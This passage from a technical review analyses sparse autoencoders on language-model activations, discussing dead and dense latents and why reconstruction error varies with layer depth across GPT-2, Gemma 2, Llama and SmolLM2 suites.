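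He and colleagues' figure of about 10% for Llama Scope is a target for the whole suite, so it doesn't show a trend with depth. In Geneformer, the cell-biology model, the number of dead latents rises from 0 to 70 out of 4,608, but dips to between 6 and 13 at layers 9 to 11. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* interprets the dip as a revival of structured representations in the middle layers. With so few dead latents and a sample of 100,000 positions, the dip might also reflect a small change in how often the rarest latents fire.

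GPT-2 small is the only language model in the table with a clear trend. Its early layers may need fewer latents, since Bloom's SAEs at layers 0 to 3 already explain 97% to 99% of the variance and an extra latent could explain little more. But even at layer 0, where the activation depends only on the token and its position, there are more distinct inputs than latents. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, twice the number of latents. Many of those tokens are rare, so reconstructing them poorly adds little to the average error, but extra latents could still represent them.

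The SmolLM2 SAEs, which have 32 latents per coordinate like Bloom's, show that early layers can keep a full dictionary alive, at least when trained with an auxiliary loss. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* card cautions that the result is not "unassisted" because of this loss. It also gives no sample size for the share of dead latents. The suite has no test for duplicate latents, so some of the live ones may contribute almost nothing.

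The other reading is that the training recipe kills more latents in early layers, but the scale of the activations alone doesn't explain the pattern. If Lang is right about Bloom's loss, the fixed L1 coefficient has a stronger effect where activations are small. Layer 0 should then have a far larger share of dead latents than layers 1 and 2, because its activations are only about an eighth or a ninth as long. But the dead shares at layers 0, 1 and 2 are 20%, 17% and 20%. Between layers 2 and 4, the dead share falls from 20% to 2.3%, although the estimated activation length grows by only a third.

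L0 fits the pattern better. In Bloom's suite, the four layers with many dead latents have an L0 between 12 and 26, and every other layer has an L0 above 33. Experiments at a single site also link low L0 to latent death:

- In *Explanations that Transfer*, the dead share for Gemini embeddings without the auxiliary loss falls from 29% to 14% to 4% as $k$ goes from 64 to 128 to 256.
- *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found dead latents only at its lowest setting, $k = 16$, and they had disappeared by the end of training.
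- *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that SAEs with a low $k$ take much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when the dictionary is wide.

When fewer latents fire on each token, fewer receive gradients, while the total number of latents stays the same. Both readings may therefore be partly right. Early layers of GPT-2 small reach a good reconstruction with few active latents, and the L1 penalty then keeps L0 low, which leaves some latents without gradients. Because of the ghost-gradient bug, Bloom's training did little to revive them.

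A fixed-$k$ suite trained without an auxiliary loss would test whether low L0 is the main cause. It could not be if layer 2 of GPT-2 small still had many more dead latents than layer 8 at the same $k$. Such differences are possible, since the share of dead latents in ESM3 varies across layers from over 80% to under 20% with $k$ fixed at 64. However, the mean offset plays a large part in ESM3, and it is small in GPT-2.

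### Density histograms by layer

Dead latents form the far-left spike of a density histogram, and the rest of the histogram also changes with depth. In *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom describes a higher-frequency peak that grows with each layer and sees no dense latents after layer 5. He suggests that later layers may contain more features.

The growth of the peak also follows from the rise in L0. Firing frequencies add up to L0, which is 71.1 at layer 9. If no latent there fires on more than 1% of tokens, at least 7,110 latents must fire regularly to reach that sum, and even then each would have to fire on a full 1%. When the dense end of the histogram empties while L0 rises, ordinary latents have to fire more often. (Bloom uses both 1% and 10% as cut-offs for dense latents and doesn't specify which one applies here. With a cut-off of 10%, the minimum is only 711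 latents.)

He et al. show latents' firing frequencies for layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B. The mean frequency can vary little with depth because $k$ is constant. L0 is also the same at both widths, so the wider SAEs' mean frequency is about four times lower, or 0.6 lower on a base-10 logarithmic axis.

The shift may differ between latents. A wider dictionary can replace one broad latent with several specific ones that each fire less often, but a signal present on half of all tokens may keep its dense latent at any width. One SAE can also contain both kinds of latent. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a latent that promotes next tokens starting with "R" fires on 16% of tokens, while one that promotes tokens starting with "br" fires on 0.6%.

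### What dense latents represent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) described the letter latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a study of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They used the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained additional TopK SAEs for some tests.

In their main experiment, they tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from training. They took an SAE for layer 25, the last layer, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Both results held at two widths. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, so longer training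 didn't remove them.

Many dense latents, including most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, each latent can fire on up to half of all tokens.

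The share of dense latents spikes briefly at layers 0 to 4, stays nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23, and rises at the last two layers. Sun and colleagues attribute the early spikes, which come mostly from latents just above the 5% and 10% cut-offs, to variability in SAE training. The 21 letter latents at layer 25 make up 20% of its dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each dense latent fires on at least 10% of tokens, so together they contribute at least 10.5 to L0.

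The kinds of dense latent change more with depth than their number does.

| Kind | Where it appears | What its activation follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and paragraph position | mostly before layer 10 | distance from the last full stop or line break |
| Text position | throughout | distance from the start of the text |
| Meaningful word | early layers | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
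| Context-binding | middle layers | the current topic, which differs between texts |
| Nullspace | prominent at the last layer | directions with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| Alphabet | dense only at the last layer | the first letter of the next token |
| Principal component | one pair at many layers | the direction of greatest variance |

Context-binding latents are the kind whose interpretation is least certain. They fire on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning depends on the text. In one article, a pair at layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separates healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair while the model wrote a continuation, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The second model chose neither in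 2% to 5% of cases for the best pairs when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This supports the idea that the direction marks whichever topic is current, but the latents could also encode an abstract property that is hard to describe.

Nullspace latents account for 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. Removing one pair makes the model's predictions noticeably more confident. The effect shrinks when the final normalisation is held constant, so the model seems to use the pair's direction to control its confidence through the length of the activation vector.

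### Are dense latents training failures?

Before this work, researchers often treated dense latents as a fault. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom writes that dense latents had made some of his earlier runs look better than they were. Relaxing the sparsity penalty keeps more latents alive but encourages dense ones, so he had to balance dead latents against dense ones. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues later directly penalised high firing frequencies.

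The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense latents are not just an accident of training, because removing a specific part of the activations makes them disappear. But it covers only one layer, the one with the most distinctive dense latents. It also doesn't show that each dense latent matches a single signal in the model. Sun and colleagues point out that latents which nearly always fire together can mix several signals and still reconstruct them well. They explain less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. Dense latents could therefore reflect a subspace that really is dense and still represent its individual signals poorly.

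Training also affects whether dense latents appear. Bloom's L1-trained SAEs have none after layer 5 of GPT-2 small, but Sun and colleagues found dense latents, many in opposite pairs, in a TopK SAE they trained on layer 11 of the same model. The L1 penalty may explain this, because it penalizes the size of every activation, whereas TopK adds no penalty when a latent fires strongly on every token. The SAEs may also have been trained at different points in the model. If Sun and colleagues number layers by the output of each block, their layer 11 comes after the last block, where Bloom has no SAE and where dense latents in Gemma 2 2B are most common.

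## Why later layers tend to be harder to reconstruct

For most language models with published figures, SAEs reconstruct the first few layers better than the layers near the middle. In the second half of the model, the error may keep rising or may fall. The table gives explained variance at selected layers of five models.

| Model | Held fixed in training | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
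|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L1 penalty | 99.2% (layer 0) | 93.9% (layer 6) | 91.1% (layer 10), 93.3% (layer 11) |
| Gemma 2 2B | L0 of 40 | 84.1% (layer 2) | 71.9% (layer 14) | 76.1% (layer 20) |
| Gemma 2 9B | L0 of 60 | 94.2% (layer 0) | 68.5% (layer 20) | 76.6% (layer 31), 70.4% (layer 39) |
| Pythia-70m, shared SAE | L0 of 32 | 93.1% (layer 0) | 87.9% (layer 2) | 86.3% (layer 4), about 96% (layer 5, estimated) |
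| SmolLM2 | L0 of at most 50 | 96.4% (layer 2) | 98.9% (layer 11) | 87.3% (layer 29) |

SmolLM2 is the clearest exception, because its best-reconstructed layer is more than a third of the way through the model. Even in SmolLM2, explained variance falls between layers 2 and 6 before jumping at layer 11.

The ends of the curves are hard to compare because the last SAE sits before the final block in GPT-2 small and after it in Pythia-70m. The Gemma 2 figures leave out the last layer. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* specifies only that its SAEs are on the residual stream, so the layer 29 SAE could sit before or after the final block.

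There are five main explanations for the larger errors in later layers. Each makes separate predictions for suites with a fixed L0 and for suites with a fixed penalty, where part of the difficulty appears as a higher L0.

### Growing activation norms

In most models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) measured this growth in several models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. These averages exclude the first token position, where the norm follows a different curve. In GPT-2 small the growth is faster than exponential, and in some models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, the norm falls.

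*The residual growth landscape*, a survey of 43 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, divides the norm at the last layer by the norm at the first. The ratio ranges from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B and is unrelated to model size. The survey's ratio for GPT2-XL is 510, while growth of 4.5% per layer across all its layers would give about 8. The two sources evidently measure different things, so their figures should not be combined.

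Growth in the length of activation vectors does not by itself change relative error when L0 is fixed. If the L1 penalty is fixed instead, this growth can explain part of the rise in L0 in GPT-2 small, provided Bloom's code used plain squared error. But it should then also lower the relative error, which actually rises.

Results from other models are also evidence against norm growth as the cause. In Gemma 2 9B, activation norms are 3.6 times as large at layer 31 as at layer 9, but explained variance is nearly the same. Qwen3-1.7B has the steepest norm growth in the survey, yet He, Wang and colleagues found that delta loss on its instruction-tuned version improves from layer 4 to layer 27. Very large values at the first token could inflate Qwen's growth figure, so the Gemma comparison is more reliable.

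Norm growth may still affect reconstruction indirectly. Every block normalises its input, which makes it hard for a later block to cancel an earlier vector exactly. The post suggests that models instead write new vectors at a larger scale, so the earlier ones make up less of the normalised input. As evidence, it reports that the attention weights in GPT2-XL grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

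If the length of the residual stream grows by a factor $g$ per layer, then after $d$ layers a vector that no later block changes has $g^{-2d}$ times its original share of the squared length. The table shows how quickly this share falls. The figure for Gemma comes from the activation lengths on Neuronpedia, and the one for GPT-2 small comes from the rough lengths implied by Bloom's results.

| Model | Layers | Growth per layer | Layers until an unchanged vector's share halves |
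|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 5 to 41 | 4.5% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 to 31 | 6.0% | 6.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 1 to 11 | 12.6% | 2.9 |

An SAE loses little by leaving out a vector that has become small relative to the whole activation, so fast growth in activation length could make a layer easier to reconstruct. In GPT-2 small, this growth speeds up to about 22% per layer between layers 9 and 11. If later blocks left the layer-9 activation unchanged and wrote only in directions perpendicular to it, that activation would make up about 45% of the squared length at layer 11. The faster growth might contribute to the better reconstruction at layer 11, but nobody has tested this. The calculation also ignores any information that later blocks write again. The post finds that updates uncorrelated with the stream would be far too small to produce the growth in GPT2-XL, so that model's blocks must partly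 reinforce what is already in the stream.

### More information per token

The input to GPT-2 small's first block depends only on the token and its position. By later layers, attention has added information from earlier tokens, and the MLPs have computed new features from the result. If more features are present at once, an SAE needs more active latents to reconstruct them.

Suppose an activation is the sum of $n$ perpendicular features of equal strength, and a TopK SAE has learned all of their directions but can use only 50 latents. The share of the squared length that it misses is

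$$1 - \frac{50}{n},$$

which is 17% for 60 features and 33% for 75. An SAE with a sparsity penalty would instead activate all of the features, provided that each one reduced the error by more than it added to the penalty. Its L0 would rise from 60 to 75 and its error could stay the same. Real features differ in strength, so some would fall below the cut-off and the error would rise as well.

Both kinds of suite fit this prediction in the first half of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance falls with depth when L0 is fixed, and L0 rises with depth when the penalty appears to be the same at every layer. In GPT-2 small, L0 and error both increase up to layer 9.

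In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom writes that it makes sense for later layers to have more active features. His spot checks suggested that SAEs with a higher L0 were still interpretable, so the extra active latents are probably not just noise. He gives too few examples, all of them selected, to establish a trend in what latents represent, but some do differ with depth. A layer-2 latent fires on the letter "c" as a piece of a longer word, a layer-5 latent on short passages of thanks or apology, and a layer-10 latent on violence and conflict. Another layer-2 latent, however, promotes the first names of presidents.

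Token identity is the best predictor of the length of the reconstruction error only in the first few layers. Engels and colleagues connect this to earlier research suggesting that very early layers mostly process each token separately. At later layers, how hard a token is to reconstruct depends much more on its context.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) divides a language model's layers into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads broadly over earlier tokens, though this phase can be as short as one layer. Between about 20% and 85% of the way through the model, many attention heads focus on the first token and bring in little new information. In the remaining layers, attention is more local and selective.

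If context drives the error, explained variance should fall fastest in the early layers. In Gemma 2 2B, it falls by 1.5 percentage points per layer between layers 2 and 5, 1.0 between layers 5 and 10, and 0.65 between layers 10 and 14. The decline slows but continues well beyond the first 20% of the model. MLPs could account for the later decline, since they can compute new features from context that attention has already gathered.

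More information per token doesn't by itself explain why explained variance improves again in the second half of both Gemma 2 models and at layer 11 of GPT-2 small. The explanation would also require these activations to contain fewer strong features, perhaps because old ones fade or because the model has combined them into a prediction. The number of active latents in McDougall and colleagues' multi-layer models fits this idea, since it rises through the network and drops near the end. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the SAEs and not from a separate count of the model's features.

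### Error by position in the text

Later tokens in a text also have more context, so comparing error across token positions offers a second test. Lieberum and colleagues found that at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with a fixed penalty, error rises rapidly over the first few tokens at all three sites, after which the sites differ.

| Site | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | keeps rising and levels off gradually |
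| Attention output | rises slightly, nearly flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP output | peaks around the tenth token, then falls slightly |

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. The residual stream contains the output of both. If the amount of context determines how hard an activation is to reconstruct, we would expect the long rise in reconstruction difficulty seen in the residual stream.

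JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents on some tokens than on others. If later tokens have a higher L0, the error curve understates how much harder they are to reconstruct. The effect of position on delta loss is less clear. The measurements are noisy, but there are signs that delta loss is slightly lower at the first few tokens.

Llama Scope tested its SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as the texts used in training. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, even though L0 had risen from 50 to 55. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of L0, the increase at an equal L0 would be about 17%. The extra context may be the cause, but the SAEs were also not trained on such late positions, and the long documents came from a different collection of texts.

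A stronger test would compare the position curves at different layers. The input to GPT-2's first block contains no context, so a longer preceding text shouldn't make a token harder to reconstruct there. The effect should appear after the first attention layer and grow as the model adds context. Lieberum and colleagues describe the curves at other layers as qualitatively similar, but they don't report how steeply the curve rises at each layer.

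### Too few latents

A layer might also be hard to reconstruct because the dictionary is too small, even if each token has few features. For example, a model could represent a million topics at one layer, with only two or three present at any time. An SAE with 16,384 latents would then miss most topics even if it had no limit on L0.

Narrow SAEs miss some features. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a latent in the wide SAE that fires only on text about Brexit. The most similar latents in the smaller SAEs represent historical movements in general. However, a wider SAE can also improve reconstruction without finding new features, by learning one latent for a frequent combination of existing features. This saves an active latent whenever the combination appears.

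If some layers are harder to reconstruct because their SAEs have too few latents, those SAEs should have few dead latents. GPT-2 small fits this, since only its early layers have dead latents. SmolLM2 is no evidence either way, because its SAEs were trained with an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

The gap in error between layers should also shrink as the SAEs get wider. Studies of SAE width often fit the error with a power law and a constant. For layer $\ell$ and width $M$, at a fixed L0,

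$$\text{FVU}_\ell(M) = F_\ell + B_\ell M^{-\beta}.$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the error that would remain at any width, and $B_\ell M^{-\beta}$ is the part that shrinks as latents are added. The table gives two hypothetical cases in which the late layer starts with twice the error of the early layer. The last column uses widths four times as large, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Case | FVU at the smaller width | FVU at four times the width |
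|---|---|---|
| Early layer: 5% permanent, 5% removable | 10% | 8.5% |
| Late layer with too few latents: 5% permanent, 15% removable | 20% | 15.6% |
| Late layer with a higher floor: 15% permanent, 5% removable | 20% | 18.5% |

With too few latents, the gap falls from 10 to 7.1 percentage points. With a higher floor, it stays at 10.

Llama Scope is well suited to this test because it has SAEs of two widths at every layer, with the same $k$. The wider SAEs have higher explained variance and lower delta loss. Llama Scope plots these results for every layer but doesn't state the gain at each layer in the text. Gemma Scope's two widths would first need to be matched by L0, and its wider SAEs were trained on twice as many tokens.

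Two widths can show whether the gap shrinks, but fitting the curve's three terms takes at least three. In Gemma 2 2B, layers 5 and 19 have a third width of about a million latents, which is just enough to solve for the three terms but leaves none to check the fit. Layer 12 has seven widths, including the million-latent one. The million-latent SAEs also trained on more text, 16 billion tokens, so some of their advantage could come from longer training.

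At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where reconstruction is worst in the fixed-L0 suite, Engels and colleagues found that the fitted curve levels off above zero, so even a very wide SAE would leave some error at an L0 of about 60. This estimate relies on extrapolation, but it suggests that a shortage of latents can't explain all of the error.

Lawson and colleagues' results on Pythia-70m are more direct evidence against this explanation. If the later layers were especially short of latents, sharing one dictionary between all six layers should hurt them most. Sharing hurts layer 4 least, although that layer has the largest error of the five they compared. However, the model is very small, and similar layers may share latents, which could complicate the comparison. For larger models, we still lack evidence of how much each layer gains from a wider dictionary.

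### One direction with most of the variance

Sometimes the middle layers may only look easy. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but explains only 60% of the variance in all other directions. Its explained variance is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96.$$

If the same direction holds only 10% of the variance at a later layer, an equally good SAE scores 64%.

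Massive activations can produce such a direction. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that these activations appear suddenly at one layer in each model they study. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the MLP and the normalisation before it enlarge the first token's activation several hundredfold. The residual stream carries this activation to later blocks. Its direction hardly changes with the text or between layers, so an SAE could reconstruct it with a single latent.

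*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge in early layers of a GPT model and Pythia 160M, then persist. In experiments with the residual connections removed, massive activations still formed early but mostly did not reach later layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculate how much of the squared length such a token must concentrate in one direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first activation and $R$ the total squared length of all the others in the text. With $c = M/R$, the largest direction's share is at least

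$$p_1 \geq \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations align with the first. They call $p_1$ anisotropy. It doesn't subtract the mean, so it corresponds most closely to the uncentred version of explained variance. The table gives the minimum when $\alpha$ is zero and all activations after the first have the same length.

| First activation's length, relative to the others | Text of 128 tokens | Text of 1,024 tokens | Text of 8,192 tokens |
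|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 times | 98.7% | 91% | 55% |
| 1,000 times | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

In six models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, the norm of the first token's activation rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in layers 0 to 5. First tokens make up a larger share of shorter texts, so the length of the evaluation texts can change explained variance even if the SAE is equally accurate at every token. Near the end of the model, the norms of the first token and the other tokens become comparable again.

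They also tested whether massive activations cause the concentration. In Llama 3 8B, they removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token and left the rest of the model unchanged. Entropy, which is low when a few directions hold most of the squared length, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some models, including Pythia-410M, form massive activations in several stages, and removing only one stage had a partial effect.

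Their results fit one of the unexplained jumps in earlier suites. In Pythia-410M, they find the transition always happens at layer 5. Lawson and colleagues' separate SAEs for the same model show a sharp change in error between layers 4 and 5. The match doesn't prove that the massive activation caused the change, but it justifies recalculating the error without the first position.

For SmolLM2, the evidence is mixed. A dominant direction that appeared at layer 11 and then stayed the same size could explain both the jump and the slow decline after it. If the SAEs reconstructed the other directions equally well at every layer, the length of the rest of the activation would have to grow by about 15% per layer to raise the error from 1.1% at layer 11 to 4.9% at layer 22. That is close to the 13% estimated for GPT-2 small. However, massive activations usually start before layer 11.

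A dominant direction can't explain the whole decline. If an SAE reconstructs that direction at least as well as the others, the total FVU is a lower bound on the error in the other directions. The total is 6.0% at layer 10 and stays above that from layer 23 to layer 29, where it is 12.7%. So if layer 10 had no dominant direction yet, the late layers must be harder to reconstruct even when that direction is excluded. Shorter training may account for some of the difference, especially at the last three layers.

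Massive activations should matter much less in suites that leave out the first position. Gemma Scope does this by excluding the start marker, and Llama Scope excludes the marker from training. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so its massive activation falls on the first ordinary token. A suite for that model could exclude every special token and still include the massive activation.

Gemma Scope also allows a test of concentrated variance at a fixed penalty. If one direction holds a share $w$ of the squared length after rescaling, the penalty is $1/(1-w)$ times as strict relative to everything else. If a direction in the middle layers held 90%, the penalty would be ten times as strict, so those layers should have a low L0 and high explained variance. In Gemma 2 2B, they have a high L0 and low explained variance. Concentrated variance therefore can't explain the curve for Gemma 2 2B, although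 it may be hiding similar difficulty in the middle layers of SmolLM2.

GPT-2 small doesn't show the pattern either. Its explained variance falls at every layer up to layer 10, with no sudden improvement where a massive activation might appear. The lack of a sudden improvement could also depend on the evaluation code, because averaging the error ratio over tokens would give the first position little weight.

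Anisotropy and entropy measure how the activations' squared length spreads across directions. Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of one but spread over two directions. An SAE could therefore reconstruct a layer poorly even if its intrinsic dimension is low. The suites' published results don't include intrinsic dimension by layer, so whether it varies with reconstruction error is an open question.

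### Structure that sparse directions fit poorly

The last explanation is that later activations contain more information that no sparse sum of directions can represent well. Examples include features that lie on a circle and components spread thinly over many directions. At a fixed L0, the error would then stay high however many latents the SAE had. At a fixed sparsity penalty, an SAE might activate more latents to approximate this information, or leave it out if each latent reduced the error too little to offset the penalty.

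The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 stays about constant at the middle layers as the SAE gets wider, but may fall at other layers. This could mean that reconstruction error has a higher floor in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. However, Engels and colleagues attribute much of the nonlinear error to the SAE itself, which can get the strength of a latent wrong even if the activation is perfectly sparse.

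Another of their tests gives some evidence against a large unstructured component. Using 329 SAEs across Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they predicted the squared lengths of different vectors from the original activation. The activation's own squared length was almost perfectly predictable, as one would expect from a sum of nearly perpendicular features, while that of the nonlinear error was much less predictable. But a single direction whose strength varies a lot could also make an activation's length easy to predict, so the test doesn't establish that the whole activation is sparse.

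The results by layer don't closely match reconstruction quality. The length of the full SAE error is hardest to predict in the first few layers and the last few, but the first layers are the easiest to reconstruct in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. Low predictability therefore doesn't show how much of an activation resists sparse reconstruction. The share of dense latents barely changes across the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't explain reconstruction quality there either.

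He and colleagues suggest that several components may write the same feature together, each adding only a small part. They use this to explain why residual-stream SAEs outperform those on single sublayers. Some features could then be incomplete in the middle of the model and complete in later layers. This would explain why reconstruction sometimes improves in later layers, but it would also make the earliest features hard to reconstruct while the model is still writing them.

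If earlier SAEs captured pieces of a feature that a later SAE misses, their outputs should help to predict its error. Engels and colleagues tested this with linear regressions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE reconstructions of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output each predicted 6% to 10% of the variance in the later SAE's error. They predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. Earlier SAEs had therefore found some of the missing information in a sparse form, but each regression left at least 90% of the total error variance unexplained.
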